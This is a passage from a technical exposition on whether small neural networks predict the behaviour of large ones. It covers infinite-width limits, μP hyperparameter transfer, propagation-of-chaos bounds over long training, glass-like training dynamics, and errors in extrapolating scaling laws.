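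For Wikitext-103, Vyas and colleagues averaged the differences in predictions over 100 test points. This average would probably miss a disagreement that occurs on one input in 10,000. They also did not train their transformers further to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on whether such behaviour carries over from narrow models to wide ones.

### Why many narrow networks don't make a wide one

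If narrow networks were just noisy copies of a wide one, averaging their outputs would recover the wide network's behaviour. Vyas and colleagues tried this and found that it doesn't. A simple model shows why. Suppose a network of width N gives the output

f_N = f_∞ + b/N + z/√N,

where f_∞ is the infinite network's output, b is a shift shared by all networks of that width, and z is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² that depends on the starting weights. These powers of N are the ones that the theory of finite-size corrections gives for a fixed amount of training. If the infinite network misses the target by r, the average squared error of an ensemble of E networks is

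(r + b/N)² + σ²/(EN) = r² + 2rb/N + b²/N² + σ²/(EN).

A large ensemble removes the last term, which comes from variance. The terms containing b come from bias and shrink only when the networks get wider. If the infinite network has solved the task, r is zero and the larger of the two bias terms disappears. This fits the experiments, where bias was larger on harder tasks. In narrow networks, bias was much larger than variance, and a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrower ones. On ImageNet, the benefit of averaging levelled off after about three networks.

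Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the kernel, which in the lazy limit sets how fast each component of the error decays. Narrowing the network barely changed those rates, but it put more of the task into the components that decay slowly. This happens in every narrow network, so averaging over them cannot remove the bias. The kernels of the trained CIFAR-5m networks showed the same pattern.

Repeating a small experiment from more random starts therefore makes the results more precise for small networks without showing how large ones behave.

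### Repeated data breaks the agreement

Vyas and colleagues also trained networks for many passes over 200,000 of the CIFAR-5m images. Training errors became tiny, and losses on the training images no longer converged as width increased. Even in the widest networks, neither bias nor variance reached zero on those images, though both nearly did on new ones.

That result did not hold when half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were noisy. Performance on new images also varied with width, and variance was much larger than with clean labels. Some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. This is probably because a network can fit random labels only by memorising them, and how it does so depends on its spare capacity and starting weights. A developer who tests small models on fresh data and then trains a large one on many passes over noisy data is therefore working outside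 the conditions in which the agreement was found.

### How fast does the gap close?

Shrinking differences between successive widths don't prove that a limit exists. The sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on change by less and less, yet they grow without bound. To check for this, Vyas and colleagues fitted the curve

Loss = C N^(−β) + D

to training losses after two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103. D is the estimated loss at infinite width, and C N^(−β) is the finite-size correction. The curve fitted very closely (R² above 0.99), with β well above zero, which suggests that the losses do approach a limit. A curve with three adjustable constants can follow many smooth declines, however, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds.

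In the simplest theory of finite-size corrections, the gap is a series a₁/N + a₂/N² + ... . The first term dominates in a wide enough network, so β should be 1 for every task. The fitted values varied between tasks and differed significantly from 1. The networks could still be approaching a limit, but late in training they were too far from it for the first correction alone to describe the gap.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, found a similar departure in transformers modelled on Llama, a family of language models. On Wikitext-103, the gap shrank as N^(−0.52). With β at 0.52, a network must be about 84 times as wide to cut the gap tenfold, compared with 10 times as wide if β is 1.

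The difference matters even when the measurements are good. Suppose that doubling the width lowers the loss by 0.1. Going from there to infinite width would lower it by another 0.1 if β = 1, but by another 0.23 if β = 0.52. A developer who assumed the simple theory, with β = 1, would conclude that the small network was much closer to its limit than it was.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

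Width consistency is useful to developers when they choose hyperparameters, the settings picked before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Trying many combinations on a large model is too expensive, so developers would like to find the best ones on a small model and reuse them on the large one.

This works only if the settings are expressed in the right units. Suppose someone multiplies a sum of n random +1s and −1s by a constant c and wants a result of typical size 1. At n = 100 the best c is 0.1, but at n = 10,000 the same c gives a result of typical size 10. If they write c = α/√n and tune α instead, the best value is 1 at both sizes. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and others, uses a more general version of this example to explain why μP should allow settings to transfer. In its test on small images, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold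 between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual scaling but stayed stable under μP.

The larger tests gave these results:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Result with transferred settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Median score 35.33 | 35.00, tuned directly with the same computation |
| English–German translation, 211 million | 15 million | Median score 26.34 | 26.40, published settings |
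| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731, published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

Higher translation scores and lower losses are better. Tuning for BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, took about as much compute as training it once. Tuning for GPT-3 used a model 168 times smaller and took 7% of the compute of the full training run.

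The GPT-3 comparison is the most impressive but the least controlled. The improvement can't be credited to the settings alone, because the retrained baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention and the new model used higher-precision arithmetic after numerical problems made its training diverge.

It also shows that a model with lower loss can do worse on a particular task. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. The transferred model had the lower loss and scored higher without worked examples, at 73.5% against 70.8%, but it scored lower when given several examples, at 74.7% against 77.1%. The two models were the same size, so this mismatch arose without any extrapolation across sizes.

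Not every setting transfers. *Tensor Programs V* excludes settings that mainly control overfitting, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. The small model also has to be big enough, with a width of about 256 and a depth of about 4 in the language experiments, and it has to train for at least 5,000 steps.

### Why transfer can work far from the limit

The best training settings can transfer from a small model to a large one even when the two models are not nearly the same. If they were, nobody would need to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* presents this as a puzzle, because the best settings must settle at a width where the network's predictions are still improving as width grows.

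Ghosh and colleagues approached the puzzle by comparing how fast two quantities shrink as width n grows. Let a_n be the gap in best achievable loss between width n and infinite width, and b_n the gap in the best settings. Near its lowest point, a plot of loss against a setting is shaped like a bowl, so a setting that is off by b_n raises the loss by about b_n². They call transfer "fast" if this increase shrinks to zero faster than a_n. They prove that, for large enough compute budgets, transfer must be fast for tuning on a small model to beat tuning the large model directly with the same computation.

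Proving that the best settings approach a limit is therefore not enough, because they could approach it too slowly to be useful. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), which proves such a limit for linear networks, leaves that possibility open. Ghosh and colleagues found some artificial tasks where borrowing settings is useful and others where it isn't. In a model with fixed random features, both a_n and b_n shrink at least as fast as 1/n, so the performance lost by borrowing settings shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². When a network with one hidden layer was trained to classify points as inside or outside a 64-dimensional ball, b_n² shrank only about as fast as a_n, even under μP. In a third task, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the value found on narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones.

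Tuning at small width worked better on real language data. In four-layer Llama-style transformers, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was nearly ideal at widths up to 2,048, even though the loss was still improving with width. To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split each training step into the directions that reduced the loss most and the rest. In one comparison, the 60 strongest directions in each weight matrix accounted for most of the improvement and looked almost the same at every width. The other directions benefited from extra width but had little influence on the best learning rate.

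They describe this evidence as qualitative, and the explanation may be incomplete. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) argues that the speed of transfer depends both on having a few dominant directions and on how finite width disturbs the loss near the best setting.

So transfer is good evidence that the best settings have stabilised, but poor evidence that anything else has. A developer who knows the best settings for training a large model may still be unable to predict how it will behave.

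### Where transfer breaks down

Depth is the best-studied problem. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers, multiplying each layer's correction by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. The best learning rate changed with depth under the usual scaling, under μP alone, and with α = 1/2. It stayed stable only with α = 1, in a parameterization they call CompleteP.

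Their explanation involves a depth version of lazy training. When a layer's correction is a product of two weights, each weight must move by about L^(α−1) per step to keep the overall change in the signal finite. Changing one weight at a time then contributes L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L. Changing both together adds a further L^(−α) × L^(2α−2), which is L^(α−1) times as large. With α = 1/2, that ratio is 1/√L, or about 0.09 at 128 layers, so each layer behaves almost like its linear approximation. The ratio is 1 at every depth when α = 1, so a deep network keeps a shallow network's balance of linear and nonlinear effects.

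This is evidence for the 1/L limit over 1/√L, at least for models like these, though the choice between them remains unsettled. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the computation relative to μP at the best shape tested, and 34.4% with 179 layers. But Dey and colleagues had tuned the settings at two layers, so part of the saving arose because μP's settings suited deep models poorly. In a different setup, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate halved between 8 and 24 layers without a depth rule. With one, it stayed nearly constant, which reduced the need for tuning, but the best achievable losses were comparable.

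Depth also caused problems in a test on image models in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026). Settings from a 12-layer model worked well under μP on larger models of similar depth, but a much deeper model underfitted its training data.

The training algorithm also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced Adam, the standard choice for transformers, with a newer method called Muon, the best learning rate drifted more, and reusing settings from smaller networks hurt performance more at large widths. Muon belongs to a family of methods that reshape each update using the structure of a whole weight matrix. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) suggests a reason for failures in this family. The update involves only a few directions at infinite width but many at realistic widths with large batches, so the limit describes real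 networks poorly. Splitting the matrices into blocks and capping the size of updates largely fixed the problem. The same paper found consistent loss curves across widths for transformers under μP, though after only 100 million tokens of training.

Short runs can fail to show how some settings affect longer ones. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that in a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well only when the amount of shrinkage did not depend on the learning rate. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best peak learning rate transferred across width but was lower for longer runs. A developer who widens a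 model and also trains it longer therefore needs a second rule to adjust the learning rate for training length.

### The usual scaling has a limit of its own

Instead of using μP, many developers start the weights at the usual size, use one learning rate for the whole network, and retune it for each model size. In practice, the best learning rate often shrinks only as about 1/√n, where n is the width, and the networks learn features well. Theory seems to rule out such good results in wide networks, because keeping the output finite requires the learning rate to shrink as 1/n, and the features then stop changing.

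*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) explains this through the loss function. With η at 1/√n, hidden responses change by a finite amount, but the logits grow as √n. Under squared error, the training signal is proportional to the error in the output, so very large logits cause very large corrections and training diverges. Language models and most image classifiers instead use cross-entropy loss, which first converts the logits into probabilities. The training signal is then the difference between a probability and 0 or 1, which never exceeds 1 in size, so the logits can grow without destabilising the rest of the network.

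Haas and colleagues tested and rejected two other explanations. The first was that weight updates stop lining up with their inputs when wide networks train for a long time, but the alignment barely depended on width even after about 2,000 batches. The second was that an early burst of instability corrects itself, but in a simplified network this did not allow larger learning rates.

Networks under the usual scaling may therefore approach a limit in which hidden features converge but the logits do not. For example, a narrow network might give one of two answers a logit 2 higher than the other, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If this difference grows with the square root of the width, it would be 8 in a network 16 times as wide, and the probability would be 99.97%. Tests on the narrow network would correctly predict the wide network's answer but underestimate its confidence, whether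 or not the answer is right.

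## Does the agreement last through long training?

The theorems on infinite width hold for a fixed length of training, but developers usually train larger models for longer. Small and large networks that agree early in training may not agree much later. Vyas and colleagues found that the loss curves of their web-text transformers separated late in training.

### Large first or long first?

In a simple magnet, a switch between two opposite states is less likely at any one step if the magnet is larger, but more likely to happen eventually if the run is longer. Suppose N coupled units all start at +1. Noise occasionally flips a unit, and the others pull it back. The state with every unit at −1 is equally favourable, but to reach it the magnet must pass through a state in which about half the units point each way. If every unit interacts equally with all the others, reaching that mixed state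 requires an energy proportional to N. The probability that noise supplies a given amount of energy falls exponentially with that amount. The chance of a switch in any one step is therefore about e^(−cN), where c depends on the temperature and the strength of the coupling, and the average wait is about e^(cN) steps.

With c = 0.05, the waits are as follows.

| Units | Average wait (steps) | Chance of a switch within 1,000 steps |
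|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 22,000 | 4% |
| 400 | 5 × 10^8 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^21 | about 2 in 10^19 |

The magnet's average depends on whether N or the number of steps goes to infinity while the other stays fixed. If N goes to infinity, the magnet never switches and its average stays positive. If the number of steps goes to infinity, the magnet switches back and forth forever and its average over time is zero, however large N is.

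A test on 100 units can therefore mislead people whichever outcome they want. Because the small magnet escapes from the +1 state, those who want that state to last will wrongly reject the large magnet, and those who want the magnet to escape will wrongly expect the large one to do so too.

Larger systems can also switch sooner. Suppose each unit has a one-in-a-million chance per step of starting a switch, which then spreads as ice does through supercooled water. On average, a switch starts after about 10,000 steps in a sample of 100 units, but after about one step in a sample of a million. The tester has to know how the switch happens before using the system's size to estimate the wait.

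*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi and colleagues, 2018) notes that the time models of glass need to cross energy barriers also grows exponentially with the number of parts, so simulations can run long enough only for small systems. The paper also compares glasses with neural networks, as described at the end of this section.

### How fast can a small gap grow?

Small and large networks can drift apart even if there are no barriers to cross. Take a network in the mean-field limit, where the output is an average over m neurons. Give each neuron an imaginary partner that starts with the same weights but moves as it would in an infinitely wide network. The gap δ between the two starts at zero and grows for two reasons:

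- The average over m neurons differs from the infinite average by about 1/√m, so the real neuron gets a slightly wrong push. Call the size of this error ε.
- Once the two neurons are apart, they get different pushes because they are in different places. This difference is at most ℓδ, where ℓ is the fastest rate at which the push changes with position.

Together these give

dδ/dt ≤ ℓδ + ε, and therefore δ(t) ≤ (ε/ℓ)(e^(ℓt) − 1).

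If we square the result, replace ε² with 1/m and write L for 2ℓ, the squared gap is at most of order e^(Lt)/m, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The second inequality follows from the first by Grönwall's inequality. The general question is how nearly the neurons, which start out independent of one another, stay independent. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

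The bound quickly becomes useless as training continues. With L = 1, keeping e^(Lt)/m at 0.01 requires about 2.2 million neurons at t = 10 and about 49 billion at t = 20, an increase by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Making the network 100 times as wide extends the same guarantee by only 4.6 units of time.

Training often has to last much longer than that, because networks with many inputs can spend a long time near their random starting point before they learn anything useful, and they can also approach the solution slowly at the end (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026, *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*).

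The exponential is only an upper limit on the gap between the two networks, because the derivation assumes that the gap always grows as fast as possible. The networks may stay close long after this limit becomes too large to guarantee it. To prove a better guarantee, we have to identify something that slows the gap's growth.

### Adding noise moves the cost to running the training

If differences between networks shrink on their own at a rate ρ, the inequality becomes dδ/dt ≤ −ρδ + ε, and the gap δ never exceeds ε/ρ, however long training lasts. Adding random noise to every training step can have a similar effect, because the noise gradually erases the influence of the starting weights.

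In *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, Chen, Ren and Wang (2023) studied training in which each neuron follows the slope of the loss and also receives independent random kicks. They proved that the distance per neuron between the finite system and its infinite limit goes to zero as the number of neurons grows, uniformly over all times. The loss must be convex as a function of the density of neurons, which holds for squared error in networks of this kind. The system must also satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees a minimum rate of forgetting.

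That minimum rate can be extremely low. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) gives a standard estimate for a simple bowl with added bumps. If the bumps change the logarithm of the neurons' density by at most B, the guaranteed rate falls by a factor of e^(4B), which is about 55 for B = 1 and about 485 million for B = 5. Halving the noise doubles B, which squares this factor. The paper adds that this exponential drop may be unavoidable in the most general setting. For networks of finite width, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reports that an earlier guarantee of this type also gets exponentially worse, in the worst case, as the number of parameters grows.

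Strong noise avoids the slow forgetting but prevents the network from settling at the lowest loss. A developer could start with strong noise and gradually reduce it. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves that this reaches the noiseless minimum if the noise starts high enough and falls in proportion to 1/log(t). Halving the noise then means squaring the training time t. The noise at t = 1,000 halves by t = 1,000,000 and falls to a quarter by t = 10^12. Noise can therefore avoid the need for exponentially many neurons, but training often takes exponentially many steps instead.

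### Neurons that leave unstable regions quickly

A gap may grow much less than the Grönwall bound allows if neurons are unstable only while they are moving fast. Suppose a neuron's alignment with the direction it has to learn is a number a between 0 and 1, which grows as

da/dt = a³.

The neuron takes about 50 units of time to go from a = 0.1 to a = 1, and a is below 0.2 for three-quarters of that time. A small gap δ between two such neurons grows as dδ/dt = 3a²δ. Dividing this by da/dt = a³ gives dδ/da = 3δ/a, so δ grows in proportion to a³, or 1,000-fold by the time a reaches 1. The Grönwall bound uses the highest growth rate, 3, for all 50 units of time, which gives a growth factor of e^150, or about 10^65.

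Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, used a property of this kind. In the problems they studied, a neuron's sensitivity to its own position is at most a constant times its speed. Their networks learn to imitate a fixed number of "teacher" neurons, and they proved that the distance between the finite and infinite systems is at most

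(a polynomial in d and t) / √(the smaller of m and n),

where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. This holds until the network has learned the task.

The main example is a target that depends on the inputs through a single hidden direction. The signal pointing to that direction can be very faint at a random start, and the information exponent k measures how faint. With d inputs, training takes a time of order d^(k/2), which is around 10,000 units when d = 100 and k = 4. A Grönwall bound with L = 1 would require about e^10,000 neurons for training that long, whereas the new result requires only a fixed power of d.

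The result depends on strong conditions. Near each teacher neuron, the loss must be shaped like a bowl. Moving one neuron slightly must also have little effect on the others on average, and the permitted effect shrinks as the training time grows. Glasgow and colleagues do not think all their conditions are necessary. The guarantee covers training only until the network has learned the task.

### A guarantee for all times

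Glasgow and Bruna remove the time limit without adding noise. They use the fact that the push on a neuron comes from the network's errors. When the errors are small, the push is weak and changes only slightly from place to place. A neuron therefore amplifies its own gap at a rate of at most C√E(t), where C is a constant and E(t) is the infinite network's excess loss at time t (its squared error above the lowest achievable value). To a first approximation, the interaction between neurons can only damp the gap.

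The total amplification is then at most

exp(C × S), where S = ∫ √E(t) dt over the whole of training.

If S is finite, the exponential stops growing. For a loss that falls as a power law, E(t) = t^(−c), the integral from time 1 to time T is

∫ t^(−c/2) dt = (1 − T^(1−c/2)) / (c/2 − 1)

for any c except 2. As T goes to infinity, this stays finite only if c is greater than 2. At c = 2 the integral is ln T, which grows slowly but without bound.

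| Excess loss falls as | Integral to T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−4) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| t^(−3) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| t^(−2) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| t^(−1) | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |
| t^(−0.5) | 41 | 1,332 | 42,000 |

These numbers go into an exponent, so the lower rows give useless bounds at late times.

Limiting the amplification is not quite enough, because the finite number of neurons keeps adding new error. If that error accumulated, the gap in the weights would still grow as t/√m. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the gap between the networks' outputs, which can stay small even when individual neurons are far apart. In a simplified case, suppose a gap X in one direction of the weights follows dX/dt = −λX + √λ × ε and changes the squared output by λX². The gap settles at X = ε/√λ. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the gap in the weights reaches 1, but the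 squared output changes by only 0.0001. A smaller λ lets the weights drift further, but the change in squared output stays at ε².

The proof tracks the remaining error terms only until a time of about m^(1/6), which is 10 for a million neurons. For later times it uses a simpler argument. By then both networks are close to the target, and they stay close because gradient descent with small enough steps does not raise the training loss. Their outputs must therefore be close to each other.

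The guarantee for late times holds because both networks have almost solved the task by then, and it covers only their outputs on the kind of data they were trained on. Glasgow and Bruna list as an open question whether quantities other than the loss behave equally well.

The bound on the squared output gap shrinks as m^(−c/6) for c between 2 and 6, and as 1/m for faster decay, apart from logarithmic factors. At c = 3, reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons. Even with c = 6 and the smallest constants the result allows, the bound multiplies 1/m by e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) and by the number of inputs. The theorem shows how the required width grows, but its constants are too large for choosing a width.

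Earlier work by Chen, Rotskoff and others reached a similar conclusion for losses that fall as t^(−4), but it let the width go to infinity before the training time. In that order, the hardest error terms vanish before they can build up. Glasgow and Bruna fix the width and then let training continue, as a developer training an actual network would. Their bound also covers a finite number of training examples and a finite learning rate.

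### Does the loss fall fast enough?

When the excess loss falls as t^(−2), each doubling of the training time cuts it to a quarter. Language models improve much more slowly. Glasgow and Bruna cite measured scaling laws, including a well-known set for language models, as evidence that many tasks do not reach the t^(−2) rate. Their theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, smooth nonlinear functions and squared error, so it would not apply directly to a transformer even if the loss fell fast enough.

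A finite S is sufficient for small and large networks to stay in agreement, but the paper shows that it is not necessary. When c is exactly 2, S is infinite, yet a modified proof still gives a bound that holds at all times. That bound shrinks at best as m^(−1/8), so cutting it tenfold takes at least 100 million times as many neurons. For slower decay, nobody has extended the proof or found a counterexample.

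The condition seems to hold for some simple tasks. Glasgow and Bruna trained networks of 32,768 neurons, which approximate infinite ones, on targets with four degrees of smoothness. With 128 inputs, the running value of S levelled off for all four targets within 512 units of time. With two inputs, it kept growing for the roughest target. Theory for a closely related problem predicts a decay of t^(−2) in that case, which is the borderline for the condition. The theorem does not cover these networks, because their nonlinear function has a sharp corner. Levelling off over a finite run also cannot prove that an integral stays finite forever.

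### Size corrections that build up during training

A simpler model shows what can happen when the loss falls slowly. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies a linear model that mimics a network in the lazy limit, where features stay fixed. The task has many components, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Component k contributes k^(−a) to the loss at the start, and the infinite model takes a time of about k^b to learn it. A model of size N has access to only N random mixtures of the components, so it can learn only the first N or so components.

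By time t, the infinite model has learned the components up to about k = t^(1/b). The rest contribute

Σ k^(−a) over k > t^(1/b), which is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/b).

A finite model follows the same curve until it runs out of components to learn, which happens when t^(1/b) reaches about N. Its loss then levels off near N^(−(a−1)). In the paper's main example, a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, so, ignoring constant factors, the loss falls as t^(−0.4) and levels off at about N^(−0.5).

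| Model size N | Time at which the loss levels off | Loss at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 320 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5,600 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Infinite | never | 0 |

A comparison at t = 100 would show little difference between these models, but at t = 100,000 the smallest model has ten times the loss of the infinite one. The ratio of a finite model's loss to the infinite model's tends to 1 as size increases at any fixed time, but grows without bound as time increases at any fixed size.

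Unlike their ratio, the difference between the losses never exceeds about N^(−0.5), so a large enough model stays close to the infinite one in absolute terms however long training lasts. This holds even though the loss falls much more slowly than t^(−2). The model is linear, unlike the networks in Glasgow and Bruna's theorem, so it does not test their result, but it does show that slow improvement alone does not necessarily end the agreement.

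The size correction also changes form during training. Bordelon and colleagues show that early in training it shrinks as 1/N for every task, while late in training it shrinks as N^(−(a−1)) for all but very easy tasks, with an exponent that depends on the task. If a developer measures the correction early and then makes the model 100 times as large, the correction would be 100 times smaller under the early rule, but with a = 1.5 the late correction will be only 10 times smaller. This may explain the exponents other than 1 that Vyas and colleagues fitted to losses late in training.

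Whether a small model stays representative thus depends on how t compares with N^b. If t grows more slowly than N^b, models approach the infinite one as they get larger. If t grows faster, their loss falls more slowly than the infinite model's. Taking t and N to infinity together, with t proportional to N^b, keeps the loss from too little training and the loss from too small a model in a fixed ratio.

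That is also the best way to use a computing budget in this model. Computation is proportional to N × t, and the loss for a given amount of it is lowest when t grows in proportion to N^b. With b = 1.25, ten times the computation means about 3.6 times the training time and 2.8 times the size. Under this rule, the size correction never becomes a negligible part of the loss, however large the budget.

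Limited data has a similar effect. When a model trains repeatedly on P examples, the gap between its loss on those examples and on new ones starts at about 1/P and grows over time, and it takes longer to appear when P is larger. When Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, wider models were consistently better. With only 5 million tokens, wider models could overfit, so extra width did not always help. If each step uses new data, the limit from data disappears and only time and size matter.

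The model leaves out feature learning, so its exponents do not carry over to networks that learn features, although the growth of size corrections may well do so. For a residual network that sorted small pictures into animate and inanimate objects, Bordelon and colleagues measured the two exponents at the start of training and found a − 1 = 0.15 and b = 2.0. In the linear model, these values make the loss fall as t^(−0.075), or about 5% for each doubling of the training time. The linearised version of the network matched the theory's prediction of how loss falls with computation. The full network, which could learn features, improved substantially faster, and its kernel kept changing throughout training.

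### Does training get stuck like a glass?

A barrier between two states caused the magnet's exponentially long waits. If training has similar barriers, it could have metastable states too. Glasses are the natural comparison, because a liquid that cools into a glass gets stuck in one of many disordered arrangements instead of reaching the one with the lowest energy.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared neural networks with glasses using a standard measurement from glass physics. They recorded a network's weights at some time t_w and measured how far the weights had moved after a further time t. In a settled system this distance depends only on t, but in a glass it also depends on t_w. The older the glass is, the longer it takes to move a given distance, which physicists call ageing.

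The tests covered four networks, from a small image network with 60,000 weights to a toy model with about 300 million, on standard image sets. Training went through three stages. At first the loss barely changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights showed ageing. Once the training loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped and the weights wandered along the bottom of the loss landscape.

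The last stage is the main evidence against large barriers. In the model glass that Baity-Jesi and colleagues used for comparison, the energy gets stuck well above its lowest value, and a glass with as many parts as these networks have weights would take an exponentially long time to get lower. The networks reached the bottom of the loss landscape within an ordinary training run. The researchers concluded that training probably slows down because there are more and more flat directions, in which changing the weights barely affects the loss. If so, the loss keeps falling slowly instead of staying level for a long time and then dropping suddenly.

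A network too small to fit its training data behaved instead like a typical glass. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) discusses the same contrast and describes the gap between solvable models and real training as an open problem. The difference matters for extrapolation because a small network can be slow for a reason that disappears in a larger one trained on the same data. Language models that see each text only once never bring their loss close to zero, so it is unclear which of the two descriptions fits them better.

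In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) made a more detailed comparison using about 10,000 networks, each with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even. To make the comparison with physics cleaner, Kerr Winter and Janssen added noise of a controlled strength, which acts as temperature.

The networks lacked some signs of a glass. As a liquid approaches the glass state, the time its particles need to rearrange grows enormously, and each particle rattles in a cage formed by its neighbours before it escapes. The networks' weights moved more slowly with less noise, but the time they needed to rearrange did not diverge at any noise level above zero, and there was no sign of cages. At low noise, however, the networks did show ageing, and some weights moved much more than others.

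Networks could fit the data once they had about 0.18 weights per training image, or roughly 11,000 weights for the 60,000 images. Enlarging a network without adding data may push it past this threshold and change how it trains.

Even above the line, whether a network reached zero loss depended strongly on its random starting weights. In a separate test with a penalty on large weights, Kerr Winter and Janssen trained 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Near the penalty strength at which learning became possible, a few stayed for a long time in a high-loss state that the others avoided. This was close to a metastable state, but it appeared only for some starting weights and in a narrow range of settings. A single training run would probably have missed it. These networks were also tiny, and both studies could observe only changes that happened within their limited training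 time. Neither rules out a rare switch after much longer training, or a late change in performance on new data while training loss stays flat, as in delayed generalization.

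## What stays the same when larger models keep improving?

As developers make models larger and train them for longer, the loss keeps falling, but the form of the curve it follows may stay the same from one size to the next. Models can keep improving even though a network at its infinite-width limit would gain nothing from more neurons, because the theorems about width hold training time fixed.

### The scaling law for loss

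A common formula for the test loss of a model with N parameters, trained on t tokens, is

L(t, N) = L₀ + A t^(−μ) + B N^(−ν).

- L₀ is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model can't know which of several plausible words comes next.
- A t^(−μ) is the extra loss from too little training.
- B N^(−ν) is the extra loss from too small a model.

Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to measured losses. The last two terms together are the reducible loss.

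Suppose A and B are 1 and both exponents are 0.5. When t and N are both 10,000, the reducible loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Making the model 100 times as large lowers the loss to 0.011, but increasing its size further cannot bring the loss below 0.01, the size-independent limit for this amount of training. Training the larger model for 100 times as long lowers the reducible loss to 0.002.

Measured exponents are much smaller. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) quotes a 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues in which the loss of language models falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N then lowers the loss by about 5%.

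The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget. Computation is roughly proportional to t × N, so making the model 1% larger means training it on 1% less data. This raises the second term by μ% of its value and lowers the third by ν% of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

μ A t^(−μ) = ν B N^(−ν).

The two shortages therefore stay in a fixed proportion, and t grows as N^(ν/μ). Bordelon and colleagues found this kind of joint limit in their linear model. For language models, the two exponents are nearly equal, and the usual rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

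### Forecasting a large run from small ones

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs. Such forecasts have since become routine. *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling analysis as a standard industrial tool for language models and cites reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Microsoft, among others. A May 2026 blog post by Will Held, cited in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), is titled "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300× past the fit".

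A small error in an exponent causes a larger error in the forecast the further we extrapolate. If the loss falls as C^(−b), where C is computation, and the estimate of b is off by δ, then the forecast at R times the computation is off by a factor of R^δ. For R = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, this factor is about 1.20, an error of about 20%.

| Extrapolation factor | Exponent wrong by 0.005 | Exponent wrong by 0.02 |
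|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2% | 32% |

A loss 20% higher than forecast can take far more than 20% more computation to correct. Suppose the true exponent is 0.05 but the developer estimates 0.07. If computation increases 10,000-fold, the developer expects the loss to fall by 48%, but it falls by 37%. Reaching the forecast loss would take a further 40-fold increase in computation.

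Careful measurement can keep the error in the exponent well below 0.02. For example, if the small runs span a factor of 100 in computation and the measured losses at the two ends are off by 1% in opposite directions, the exponent is off by 0.02/ln(100), or about 0.004.

The irreducible loss is harder to estimate. Suppose the true loss curve is 1.5 + 1.5 C^(−0.15), with C measured in multiples of the smallest run. A developer with runs at C = 1, 10 and 100 could draw a pure power law through the first and last points. With an exponent of 0.062, it would miss the middle point by only 1.4%. At C = 1,000,000, the true loss is 1.69, but the power law gives 1.27, which is 25% too low and below the irreducible loss of 1.5. A good fit to small runs therefore doesn't show that the formula has the right form.

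### Whole curves that match

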